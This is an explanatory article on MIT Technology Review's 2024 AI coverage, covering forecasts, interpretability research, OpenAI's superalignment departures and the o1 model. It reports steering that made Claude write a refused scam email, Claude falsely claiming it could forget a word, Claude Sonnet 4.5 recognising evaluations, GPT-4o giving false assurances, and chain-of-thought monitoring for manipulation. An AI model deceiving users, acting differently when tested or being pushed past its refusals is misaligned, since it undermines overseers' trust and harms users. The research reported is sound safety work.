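# MIT Technology Review's AI coverage in 2024

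## The magazine, its AI reporters and its forecasts for 2024

MIT Technology Review is a magazine and news website about new technology. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) owns it through a separate nonprofit company. The magazine began in 1899 as a journal for the university's alumni, relaunched in 1998 for general readers, and now prints six issues a year alongside daily reporting online. In 2024 its reporters wrote about attempts to understand how language models, the technology behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, work internally. They also covered OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, the departure of the people who led the company's safety work, the use of AI in elections, and the European Union's new AI law.

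On a page about itself from around 2019, MIT Technology Review describes its readers as business leaders, early adopters, entrepreneurs, investors and MIT alumni. It then had 72 staff and 3.5 million social media followers. On the same page, the magazine promises coverage independent of any influence, including that of MIT, its owner, and says its staff believe technology is "a powerful force for good". Its AI coverage was often warier than that belief suggests. Even a cheerful forecast about chatbots in January 2024 included a warning that language models invent things and are easy to hack.

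### Who wrote about AI, and in what form

A handful of people did most of the magazine's AI reporting in 2024, and its staff biographies describe three of them. Will Douglas Heaven, the senior editor for AI, has a doctorate in computer science from Imperial College London and was chief technology editor at New Scientist. Melissa Heikkilä, a senior reporter, had been a policy journalist at Politico and had also worked at The Economist. James O'Donnell, who came from the investigative programme Frontline, covers the use of AI in cars, operating theatres and chatbots. Scott J Mulligan also reported on AI that year. Heikkilä joined the magazine in May 2022 and started at the Financial Times on 27 January 2025, according to *Financial Times hires Heikkilä as AI correspondent* in Talking Biz News.

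The magazine's AI coverage appeared in several formats, which deserve different amounts of trust. A reported feature is based on the reporter's own interviews and reading, and it names the people and papers it draws on, so anyone can check it. An opinion piece by an outsider presents that person's argument, sometimes about a field in which they have a stake, and the magazine does not vouch for it the way it vouches for its own reporting. The yearly forecasts are the staff's judgement about future events.

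The newsletters are harder to classify because they mix the magazine's original reporting with other outlets' work. The staff biography of Charlotte Jee, the news editor and a former writer of The Download, calls that daily newsletter the magazine's flagship. SXSW London's speaker page, *Rhiannon Williams*, lists Williams as a news reporter and the writer of The Download. Each issue points readers to the magazine's new stories, then to selected articles from other outlets. If one of those selected articles turns out to be right or wrong, most of the credit or blame belongs to the outlet that reported it.

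The Algorithm is the weekly newsletter on AI. Karen Hao, a former senior reporter, used to write it, and Heikkilä had taken it over by late 2023. A claim in the newsletter could be first-hand reporting, expert comment on a rumour, or a link to another article. For example, _Unpacking the hype around OpenAI's rumored new Q* model_ (Heikkilä, 2023) opened with a rumour, reported by Reuters and The Information, that OpenAI had built a model called Q* (pronounced "Q star") that could do grade-school maths, and that some of its staff were alarmed. OpenAI declined to comment, and Heikkilä did not confirm that the model existed. She telephoned researchers at Edinburgh and Cambridge to ask how much such a model would matter. The same issue included a summary of a colleague's article on power grids, advertising from an AI company, and one-line digests of stories from The Washington Post, La Tribune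 and others.

### Language models, training and alignment

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, which is a word or part of a word. Once trained, the model can answer questions and write. It turns the text it receives into numbers, passes them through many layers of simple arithmetic, and produces a probability for every piece that might come next. Its parameters are the numbers inside it that are adjusted during training and stay fixed when someone uses it. Large models have billions of parameters.

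Training starts with parameters set more or less at random. A program gives the model a stretch of real text and compares the model's prediction with the piece that follows. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right piece, which is zero for a probability of 1, about 0.69 for one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The program then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this across an enormous body of text. To write an answer, the finished model predicts a piece, adds it to the text so far and predicts again.

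A model trained only to continue internet text will not reliably answer a question, let alone decline a dangerous one. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its attempts. This further training, on a smaller and more specific set of examples, is called fine-tuning. It is one of the main tools of alignment, the work of making an AI system do what its developers and users intend. Because developers supply examples and scores rather than writing the model's behaviour line by line, a model can learn to score well without learning to do quite what they wanted.

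Putting instructions or documents into the text a model receives can change what it does without changing its parameters, and this takes less computation than retraining. The magazine's forecasts for 2024 don't clearly distinguish the two methods, and the difference matters for judging one of the forecasts.

### Four predictions and their marks

MIT Technology Review published *What's next for AI in 2024* (2024) on 4 January, and the writers invited readers to come back in a year and check the results. They began by assessing their predictions for 2023, and judged that they had correctly predicted that chatbots would learn to handle images and sound as well as text, and that governments would draw up tough new rules. They called their prediction that open-source start-ups would put pressure on the big companies "half right", and said it was too soon to tell whether AI would transform the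 drug industry.

For 2024, Heikkilä and Heaven left out what they considered obvious: language models would continue to dominate, regulators would grow bolder, and arguments about bias, copyright and doom would go on. They made four more specific forecasts instead. Heikkilä predicted customised chatbots and a flood of AI-generated election disinformation, while Heaven predicted generative video and robots that multitask. In *What's next for AI in 2025*, published in January 2025, the magazine gave itself three out of four, conceding only the election forecast.

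The mark for video is fair, because the central claim, that video would be the next wave, held up. At the start of 2024 Heaven's main example was Runway, a start-up whose Gen-2 model made striking clips that lasted only a few seconds. He expected the technology to repeat everything good and bad about AI-generated pictures on a larger scale, and he reported that Paramount and Disney were exploring it. By December OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had released their flagship video models, Sora and Veo, within a week of each other. Heaven had not singled out either company as a leader in video, and the marking did not cover what he had said about film studios and actors.

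The forecast about robots is less clear-cut. Heaven argued by analogy that single large language models had replaced many small programs, each built for one task, and that the same approach might work for robots. In 2023, Google DeepMind's RoboCat had learned by trial and error to control many different robot arms. The company had also released RT-X, a general-purpose robot model, with a large training data set assembled with 33 university labs. Heaven noted that training data was still scarce. The internet has vast amounts of text and pictures but almost no record of how to do housework, so Lerrel Pinto of New York University had volunteers film their homes with an iPhone mounted on a trash picker.

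A year later MIT Technology Review marked this forecast correct because the gains from language models were still trickling down to other fields, especially robotics, but it named no robot or task. In the same article, in a passage on computer-generated virtual worlds, Heaven noted that robotics researchers still lacked good data about the real world, the same obstacle he had described twelve months earlier. The forecast was also hard to get wrong, because it said only that roboticists "are starting to build" more general-purpose machines, and Heaven's own examples showed that they had already started.

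### Did the magazine predict agents?

In January 2025 the magazine claimed the chatbot forecast as one of its three successes, explaining that its writers had been "talking about what everyone now calls agents" without knowing it. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, usually several in a row, such as searching a website, filling in a form or sending a message.

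Heikkilä's forecast was more modest. Tech companies needed to make money from their models, she wrote, and OpenAI and Google were betting on web tools that let people who can't code make their own small chatbots. Her example was a real estate agent who uploads old listings, adds photos and videos of a new property, and asks the customised chatbot for a description. The forecast doesn't mention AI agents, and in her example the chatbot writes a paragraph while the person does everything else.

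The product she had in mind already existed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPTs* (2023), a post of 6 November, announced custom versions of ChatGPT that combined instructions, extra knowledge and skills such as searching the web. Anyone could make one by describing it in conversation. Such a GPT is the ordinary model with added text, files and a few tools. Heikkilä wrote that users would "fine-tune" a powerful model at the click of a button, and that people would be tinkering with "a million little AI models". Strictly, building a GPT neither fine-tunes a model nor creates a new one. The parameters do not change, and a million GPTs can all run on one large model. This small error made the tools sound more like new AI systems than they were.

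Still, there is some support for the magazine's reading. In its post, OpenAI already anticipated GPTs that would take on real tasks, and noted that such systems are "often discussed as 'agents'". Developers could also connect a GPT to outside services. *How OpenAI is building a path toward AI agents*, a report from the launch by the technology newsletter Platformer, describes a demonstration in which a GPT scanned an employee's calendar for clashes and then took a simple action by sending a message about one of them. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) calls its new agents "an evolution of GPTs" and says there will be a way to convert GPTs into these agents.

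The details of these sources count against the magazine, though. After the launch, Platformer's writer built a GPT to copy-edit his columns in a few seconds, without code, but he noted that it "isn't really what AI developers would call an 'agent'", because it took no actions on his behalf. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told him that clear, direct actions were acceptable for now but high-level planning was not. Most of what OpenAI lists as new in 2026 was missing from the 2024 forecast: agents that work through many steps, remember what they have learned, run on a schedule and keep working while their user is away.

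Nothing in the forecast about customised chatbots would have led a reader to expect an agent like Mariner, which the magazine described in January 2025. Google DeepMind had shown the magazine's reporters the experimental agent finding a cookie recipe on the web and starting to fill an online grocery basket. Mariner stalled over which type of flour to buy, then used the browser's Back button to check the recipe and went on shopping.

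Heikkilä predicted wider use of generative AI. It "might actually become useful" for people without technical skills, and more of them would build things with it. Whether that came true in 2024 depends on how many people made custom chatbots and kept using them, and MIT Technology Review gave no figures on this when it marked the forecast correct. It graded a different, more impressive prediction instead. "Half right", the grade its writers had given their open-source forecast a year before, would have been more accurate. Of the three forecasts counted as successes, only the one about video needs no adjustment.

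### What the list left out

The largest gap in the magazine's list of predictions for 2024 is reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released its first, o1, in September 2024. By January 2025 the magazine had put models that "reason" second on its new list, and Heaven wrote that o1 had introduced "a new paradigm" in how language models work.

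The Algorithm had already focused on reasoning in its issue on Q*, less than six weeks before the 2024 list appeared. Wenda Li, an AI lecturer at the University of Edinburgh, told Heikkilä that maths is a benchmark for reasoning, and that a machine able to reason about maths could in theory learn other tasks, such as writing code. Katie Collins, a doctoral researcher at Cambridge, pointed out that many maths problems need planning over several steps. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, publicly guessed that Q* was an attempt by OpenAI at planning.

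Li also doubted that the field had the algorithms, or even the right kind of network, to solve maths problems reliably. Such doubts may partly explain why the list left the subject out. The experts Heikkilä consulted treated reasoning as important and unsolved, and the only evidence of a breakthrough was a rumour. Caution about the rumour was sound journalism but proved a poor forecast, since a year later the magazine told readers that the step-by-step method made models more accurate, particularly on maths, physics and logic problems.

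Others did take the risk, including GZERO Media's *AI will get stronger in 2024*, which relayed a forecaster's suggestion that AI tools could get much better at logical reasoning that year and so work better as "agents" to which people could delegate tasks. That is close to what happened, and it links the two developments that MIT Technology Review either missed in its list or claimed credit for afterwards.

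## Looking inside language models

OpenAI and Google can inspect every parameter of their own models without knowing why a model gave one answer rather than another. Two of MIT Technology Review's 2024 articles covered this problem. In March, Will Douglas Heaven wrote about researchers who want a theory of why training works as well as it does. In November, Scott J Mulligan wrote about a team trying to work out what the numbers inside a trained model represent.

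### Grokking and double descent

Heaven's feature of 4 March, *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why*, opens with Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards at OpenAI trying to teach language models to add two numbers. The models memorised the sums they saw and failed on new ones. Then the pair accidentally left some experiments running for days instead of hours, and a model learned to add. They and their colleagues found that in certain cases a model can seem to have failed at a task and then suddenly succeed after much more training on the same examples, which they called grokking. This calls into question the common practice of stopping training when results on unseen examples stop improving. Hattie Zhou, a researcher at the University of Montreal and Apple, asked whether anyone can be confident that a model has finished learning.

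The feature's other puzzle is about model size. A model overfits when it matches its training examples so closely, including their accidental details, that it does badly on new ones. Heaven compares this to drawing a line through dots on a chart. A straight line misses many of the dots, but a wiggly line through every dot predicts new ones poorly. More parameters allow wigglier lines, so classical statistics predicts that as a model grows, its error on new data will fall and then rise. In 2018 Mikhail Belkin, of the University of California, San Diego, and his colleagues found that for certain models the error fell, rose and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent. Belkin suspects that a bigger model can try more curves, and so is more likely to find a smooth one that fits all the dots.

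Alicia Curth, who studies statistics at Cambridge, objected that double descent is an illusion created by counting parameters. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) re-examines the experiments of Belkin's team, including one with decision trees, which sort examples into groups called leaves and predict the average of each group. Belkin's team first let a single tree grow more leaves. When it could grow no further, they raised the parameter count by adding more trees and averaging the predictions. Extra leaves let a tree follow its training data more closely, while extra trees smooth the predictions. The second descent began exactly where the team switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and Curth and colleagues could move the peak by switching earlier.

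They then replaced the raw count with an "effective" number of parameters. All the methods they studied predict with a weighted sum of the training answers. To get the effective number, they square the weights, add the squares, average the result over the new inputs, and multiply by the number of training examples. Suppose there are 10,000 training examples and a method copies the answer of the nearest one. One weight is 1 and the rest are 0, so the effective number is 10,000. If the method averages the ten nearest answers, each weight is 0.1, the squares add up to 0.1, and the effective number drops to 1,000. Plotted against this measure, the error curves become U-shaped again.

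Heaven explains the gist of this well but omits that Curth and colleagues did not test language models, which readers of a feature about those models needed to know. The researchers deliberately studied only trees, boosting (a way of training trees one after another) and linear regression. They left deep neural networks, the kind behind every language model, for later work. Heaven presents the result as a reason to think that large models might obey classical statistics after all, and reports Curth's view that the necessary maths already exists.

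The rest of the feature acknowledges how little anyone knew. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on secondment to OpenAI's superalignment team, compared the field to physics at the start of the 20th century. Heaven explained that theorists were experimenting on smaller, older kinds of model, and that their findings might not carry over to large ones. He did not mention the researchers who were already studying the inner workings of trained language models.

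### How a sparse autoencoder works

Those researchers call their field mechanistic interpretability. They try to work out how a model produces its outputs by studying its internal numbers, mostly its activations, which it computes while processing a particular input. Researchers initially hoped that each neuron, a single unit of the network, would represent one concept. But in practice a neuron is active for many unrelated concepts, according to *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google DeepMind's announcement of interpretability tools. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons and letting the combinations overlap. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) still describes this as a hypothesis.

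A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept. A model may be able to detect millions of features, but any one piece of text involves only a few. In Google DeepMind's example, a model writing about omelettes will probably use the concept of eggs but not relativity. A sparse autoencoder takes advantage of this by using a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a combination of a few features.

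It starts with a list of activations, x, from one point in the model. The first half, the encoder, turns x into a much longer list of scores, f, with one score for each possible feature:

f = ReLU(Ex + a)

E is a grid of numbers that the autoencoder learns, a is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activations from the scores:

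x̂ = Df + b

Each column of D is one feature's direction, meaning the particular mix of activations that the feature adds, and b is another list of offsets. Training adjusts E, a, D and b to make the following loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt activations. The second is the sparsity penalty, which makes every active feature cost something. λ sets the price. (This simple form assumes that every column of D has length 1.)

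In a toy example, a model has two activations, x = (3, 4), and an autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and b is zero. The rows of E are (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with offsets of 0, 0 and −0.1. The encoder computes −1, −2 and 4.9, and ReLU turns these into 0, 0 and 4.9. The decoder multiplies the third direction by 4.9 and gets (2.94, 3.92), so the reconstruction error is 0.06² + 0.08² = 0.01. With λ at 0.2, the penalty is 0.98 and the loss is 0.99.

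The autoencoder could have rebuilt x perfectly by giving the first two features scores of 3 and 4. The error would then be zero, but the penalty would be 0.2 × 7 = 1.4, so training favours the single feature. The penalty also pushes scores below their true values, a known flaw that researchers call shrinkage. In this example, a score of 5 on the third feature would copy x perfectly, but the loss would be 1.00, slightly worse than 0.99.

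Researchers train the autoencoder on activations from billions of pieces of text, without specifying which concepts it should find. They then look at the passages where a feature is most active and try to name the feature. A low loss does not guarantee that the name is right or that the language model uses the feature.

### Anthropic's features and Golden Gate Claude

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had shown in 2023 that the method worked on a tiny one-layer model, but whether it would work on a commercial one was still an open question. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published on 21 May. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a time, and together they accounted for at least 65% of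 the variation in the activations. In the largest autoencoder, 65% of the features were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million pieces of text, which left roughly 12 million working features.

The researchers tested whether a feature's concept is present when the feature is active, and whether changing the feature changes the output as its name would predict. For the first test, they had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 activations for each of four features, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. Strong activations matched well and weak ones less so. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for instance, was weakly active for other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers had picked those four features because they were easy to interpret, but they also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons and found the features significantly more interpretable.

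*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) has since cast doubt on this kind of automated grading. It reports that the scores fail to separate trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, from random ones. A feature could therefore get a good grade without reflecting anything the model had learned.

The second test is stronger evidence because the researchers intervened in the model. They "clamped" a feature, fixing its score at a chosen value while the model was running. This is a form of steering, which means influencing a model's output by changing its internal numbers. When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest recorded value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Clamping a feature for scam emails made it write a scam email, which it would normally refuse to do. In another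 trial, Claude falsely said it would "forget" a word, which it cannot do. Turning up a feature for internal conflict made it reveal the word and say that it could not forget.

For one day that week, the public could try the bridge version. Anthropic reported in *Golden Gate Claude* that the model suggested spending $10 on the bridge toll and wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge in fog. The programmer Simon Willison reported in his own *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) that when he asked the model to name a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

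The paper lists many limitations. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. They thought a full set of features would probably be orders of magnitude larger than the one they had, and that extracting every feature from every layer with their methods would take more computing than training the model had. They found features for deception, power-seeking and biological weapons, but cautioned that a model can have a concept of lying without lying. They also said they had not shown any feature to be useful for safety, only that many plausibly could be.

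MIT Technology Review does not seem to have published its own article on this research in May 2024. Six months later, it used Golden Gate Claude as an example in a story about one of Anthropic's rivals.

### Mulligan's report on Gemma Scope

That story was Mulligan's *Google DeepMind has a new way to look inside an AI's "mind"* (2024), published on 14 November. It covered Gemma Scope, a free collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models that Google DeepMind had released on 31 July. Anyone could download both the models and the autoencoders, whereas outsiders could not build directly on Anthropic's autoencoders because they worked on a private model.

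Mulligan told readers that Google DeepMind had run autoencoders of different sizes on each of the model's layers. Larger autoencoders can separate narrower concepts. In Anthropic's work, one San Francisco feature in the smallest autoencoder had split into eleven narrower ones in the largest. But fewer of DeepMind's sizes covered every layer than the article implied. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) lists only two that did so for the 2-billion-parameter model, with about 16,000 and 65,000 features, and two for the 9-billion-parameter model, with about 16,000 and 131,000. The researchers trained the other sizes, up to a million features, on one to three layers. For the 27-billion-parameter model, they trained one size on three layers. Even so, the project produced more than 400 autoencoders and over 30 million features, though many of the features are probably duplicates.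 Lieberum and colleagues called the technique "immature".

In the article's most memorable example, chatbots in 2024 often said that 9.11 was larger than 9.8. Researchers at Transluce, an AI research lab, found that the question activated parts of a model associated with Bible verses and the September 11 attacks. Verse 9:11 does come after 9:8, and September 11 after September 8. When the researchers turned those parts down, the model answered correctly. This is decent evidence that those parts contributed to the error, but not that they were its only cause.

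However, the example had little to do with Gemma Scope or sparse autoencoders. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, explain that Transluce's tools use written descriptions of every neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model. Sparse autoencoders were meant to improve on neurons as units of analysis. A reader of Mulligan's article could easily have credited the success to sparse autoencoders by mistake.

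The gender-bias experiment did use sparse autoencoders. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Samuel Marks and colleagues studied a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies. Gender and profession were correlated in its training data, so it learned to use gender as a shortcut. The researchers looked through the features behind its guesses and removed those that responded to gender, such as one for female-related words in biographies of women. They could keep features for words like "nurse" and "RN". Mulligan rightly warned that the model was very small and that the result might not hold for larger ones. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) has since repeated the test with a method that needs fewer features and much less computing time, particularly on large models. With this method, the classifier identifies professions about as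 accurately as with the original one, and its accuracy at predicting gender stays close to the 50% expected from chance. The evidence that a known bias can be removed from a classifier is thus stronger than it was in 2024, but a classifier with a few possible answers is far easier to correct than a chatbot.

Johnny Lin, the founder of Neuronpedia, which hosts the Gemma Scope demonstration, told Mulligan that nobody had managed to find a feature for deception and ban it. This fits Anthropic's warning, since a feature can be active on stories about liars without detecting lies. Lin also said that steering did not work very well yet, and that trying to make a model less violent could wipe out what it knew about martial arts.

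The article described steering as influencing a model by adjusting its parameters, which is usually wrong. For Golden Gate Claude, the researchers left the parameters unchanged and altered the activations each time the model ran. Anthropic explicitly distinguished this from fine-tuning and from adding a hidden instruction. The difference matters for safety because changing the parameters alters the model itself, whereas changing the activations is an extra step that anyone running a downloaded model can leave out.

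### From single features to whole computations

Finding a feature shows that a concept is present, but not how the model got from a question to an answer. Templeton and colleagues had begun to study this by asking Claude for the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant had played. They switched off the active features one by one and measured how much each change reduced the likelihood of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. These look like the steps a person would take, although the researchers admitted that the example was "somewhat cherry-picked" and they had studied only one layer.

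In 2025 Anthropic traced such steps through the model from input to output. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes Claude writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". "Rabbit" was already active at the break between the lines, and Claude built the second line towards it. The researchers had expected Claude to look for a rhyme only at the end of the second line. In this case, training a model to predict the next piece of text had produced something that works further ahead. The finding partly answers, for one sentence, the question Heaven raised in the March feature about how word prediction could lead to such abilities.

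Researchers raised more doubts the same year. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) described the problems the field still had to solve before it could deliver most of its promised benefits. They came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities, so this was the field's own assessment.

Neel Nanda leads the Google DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he said that the team had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had learned little in the first half of that year, because it was improving scores without checking whether the tool was useful. When the team did check, it found that sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but that simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew which concept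 they wanted to detect or change.

One such method is to run a model on two contrasting prompts, subtract one set of activations from the other, and use the difference to steer the model. Anthropic's researchers had tried something similar in 2024 with a handful of examples, and found that it mostly failed where features succeeded. But Nanda pointed to a later case at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised when it was being tested for bad behaviour, which made its perfect results hard to trust. Subtracting the difference between "this is a test" and "this is a real user" seemed to suppress that recognition, which made the tests informative again. Nanda's team has given up on understanding a model completely and now judges its methods by whether they help with specific tasks.

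Google DeepMind is still working on sparse autoencoders. Less than three weeks after the talk, its *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announced tools for every layer of every Gemma 3 model, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The tools include versions for models trained to chat, and they use a training method that fixes some flaws of the first release. The collection also adds transcoders, which predict the output of a part of the model from its input instead of copying the activations at one point. This helps researchers follow a computation from one layer to the next.

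In January 2026, MIT Technology Review named mechanistic interpretability one of its ten breakthrough technologies of the year. The choice is defensible, even though a leading team had lowered its ambitions weeks earlier, because Nanda's complaint was about one overused tool and an unrealistic goal, and the tracing work improved on anything Mulligan could have described in 2024.

Anthropic has since built an autoencoder that has English text in the middle instead of feature scores. The commentator agairola writes in *First credible LLM explainability mechanism in 3 years* that one model describes an activation in words and a second tries to rebuild the activation from those words alone. The closer the match, the more the description must have captured. agairola suggests mostly trusting descriptions that score above 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match in direction, and treating those below 0.5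 as invented. Even a description with a high score could contain a false sentence, because the score shows only that the text as a whole carries enough information to rebuild the activation.

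## OpenAI: the departures of May 2024 and the o1 reasoning model

Interpretability was also part of a larger plan at OpenAI. In July 2023 the company set up a superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems. They argued that existing alignment methods rely on people judging a model's answers, and that people will not be able to reliably judge the work of a system much smarter than they are. They therefore wanted to build an AI researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast computing power to scale up its work. To check their methods, they planned to search models' behaviour and internal workings for problems, and to train some models to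 misbehave on purpose to see whether the tests caught them.

Read literally, OpenAI's pledge was for 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, for alignment as a whole and not only for this team. People later remembered a larger promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing power. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023, the pledge would come to 20 units, or 5 a year. If the company were using 500 units a year by 2027, alignment would get 1% of them.

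MIT Technology Review covered OpenAI's superalignment team early on. In October 2023 it published a long interview in which Sutskever told Will Douglas Heaven that his new priority was to stop a future superintelligence from going rogue. In December Heaven reported on the team's first results, and the story led the magazine's weekly email, *What OpenAI’s superalignment team has been up to* (2023). The researchers had used a weak model, GPT-2, to stand in for a human supervisor and a strong one, GPT-4, to stand in for a superhuman AI. They trained GPT-4 on examples labelled by GPT-2, mistakes included, to see whether it could outperform GPT-2.

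GPT-2 could supervise GPT-4 up to a point. When trained on GPT-2's labels, GPT-4 did 20% to 70% better than GPT-2 on language tasks but less well on chess puzzles, according to a summary of Heaven's report, Best of AI's *Now we know what OpenAI’s superalignment team has been up to* (2023). This comparison doesn't show how well GPT-4 could have done with correct labels. If GPT-2 scores 60%, and GPT-4 scores 75% with GPT-2's labels and 90% with correct ones, GPT-4 does 25% better than GPT-2 but makes only half of the possible gain. Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* quotes the team's conclusion that training on human feedback "could scale poorly to superhuman models" without further work, but that large improvements were feasible.

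### Two resignations

OpenAI announced Sutskever's exit on 14 May 2024. Six months earlier he had voted with the majority of the board to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, and Altman had returned within days. Sutskever did not hint at a quarrel in his farewell post, where he wrote that he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work.) But Daily Maverick (2024) reports that he had clashed with Altman over how fast to develop AI, and cites an unnamed person who said that Sutskever's exit was the last straw for Leike.

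Leike's first public statement was just "I resigned", but on 17 May he gave his reasons. He had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities and thought far more of the company's effort should go into preparing for the next generations of models, including their security, monitoring and effects on society. His team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. His statement that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" made the headlines, including that of Goldman and Kahn (2024), *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

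It is hard to take both men's statements at face value, and Leike's deserves more weight because he made specific complaints, while Sutskever offered only general confidence. A member of the team also separately told TechCrunch that OpenAI often denied its requests for computing power. Polite farewells from OpenAI also deserved some scepticism, because Vox's Kelsey Piper reported that the company's exit agreement forbade former employees to criticise it for life, as collected in the running forum post *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but he admitted that its exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling it, and said he was embarrassed. It is unknown whether any such agreement affected Sutskever's wording.

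Commenters on the same post disagreed about what the resignations revealed. One thought the superalignment team had been a public relations exercise from the start. Another answered that a company interested only in its image would have courted policymakers, few of whom had heard of the team, and would not have paid for obscure but good research. This commenter thought OpenAI contained rival factions, and that the one that cared most about safety lost power after the failed attempt to remove Altman. The second account is not much more flattering to OpenAI, but it fits the evidence better, since the team published real work and its leaders plainly believed in it.

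OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. The company said it was integrating the work across its research, according to Silicon Republic's *Former OpenAI safety lead joins rival firm Anthropic* (2024). The remaining researchers could keep working on the same problems, but they no longer had a separate team whose leaders could argue for its share of computing power. On 28 May Leike announced he was joining Anthropic, and OpenAI formed a new safety team the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Leader Leike to Join Rival Anthropic* (2024). Sutskever started his own company in June, according to Hetzner's *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman* (2024). The company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $1 billion by September.

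MIT Technology Review broke none of this news and does not seem to have published its own analysis of the departures. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* credits Wired and other outlets with first confirming that the team was gone, and Piper's reporting on the exit agreements appeared in Vox. MIT Technology Review's readers had to follow the story through such outlets, directly or through links in The Download. This was a missed opportunity, because Heaven had interviewed Sutskever at length and explained the team's research to a general audience, so he was well placed to say what OpenAI was giving up.

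### How o1 works

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1 and the company's first reasoning model. It grew out of the project behind the Q* rumour of autumn 2023.

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. A model asked for 17 × 24 can answer immediately, or it can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and add them to get 408. The second way is more reliable because a model does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text, so writing more text gives it more computation. It can also use its earlier steps in later ones. The idea predates o1. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, traces the trick of telling a model to "think step by step" to a paper from May 2022.

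OpenAI added training by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things, a program scores the results, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI did not publish its exact method for o1, but in a simple version, the model attempts a maths problem eight times, writing a different chain of thought each time. Two attempts reach the right answer and score 1, and the other six score 0, so the average is 0.25. Training then raises the probability of the two successful chains in proportion to 0.75, the amount by which they beat the average, and lowers the probability of the others in proportion to 0.25. Over many problems, habits that lead to right answers become more common. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned habits such as correcting its mistakes, breaking hard steps into easier ones and changing approach when stuck.

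OpenAI also found that o1 became more accurate when it spent more time thinking about a question. The company plotted this on a logarithmic scale for computation, on which steady gains in accuracy require multiplying the amount of computation. This changes the economics of AI, because a developer pays for training once but pays for thinking every time someone asks a question. Friedland (2024) expected this to lead to heavy, continuous spending on answers.

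Users of o1 could not read its chain of thought, only a summary written by a model. OpenAI's reasons for hiding the original included competitive advantage and safety. The company hoped to monitor the hidden text for signs that a model was manipulating its user, and thought this would work only if it did not train the model to make that text look acceptable. It warned that the method assumes the text accurately records how the model reached its answer. OpenAI also reported that reasoning about safety rules made o1-preview harder to trick. On one set of difficult harmful requests, o1-preview responded safely 93% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o, the company's leading model until then.

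### A wedding poem and some impressive percentages

James O'Donnell covered o1 in The Algorithm on 17 September, in an issue headed *Why OpenAI's new model is such a big deal*. He had tried to use GPT-4o to prepare a wedding game in which his guests would memorise a short poem and rebuild it from letter tiles, so each letter could appear only a certain number of times. GPT-4o kept breaking the limits while producing false assurances that it had met them. The new model came close but used too many Ts and Ss.

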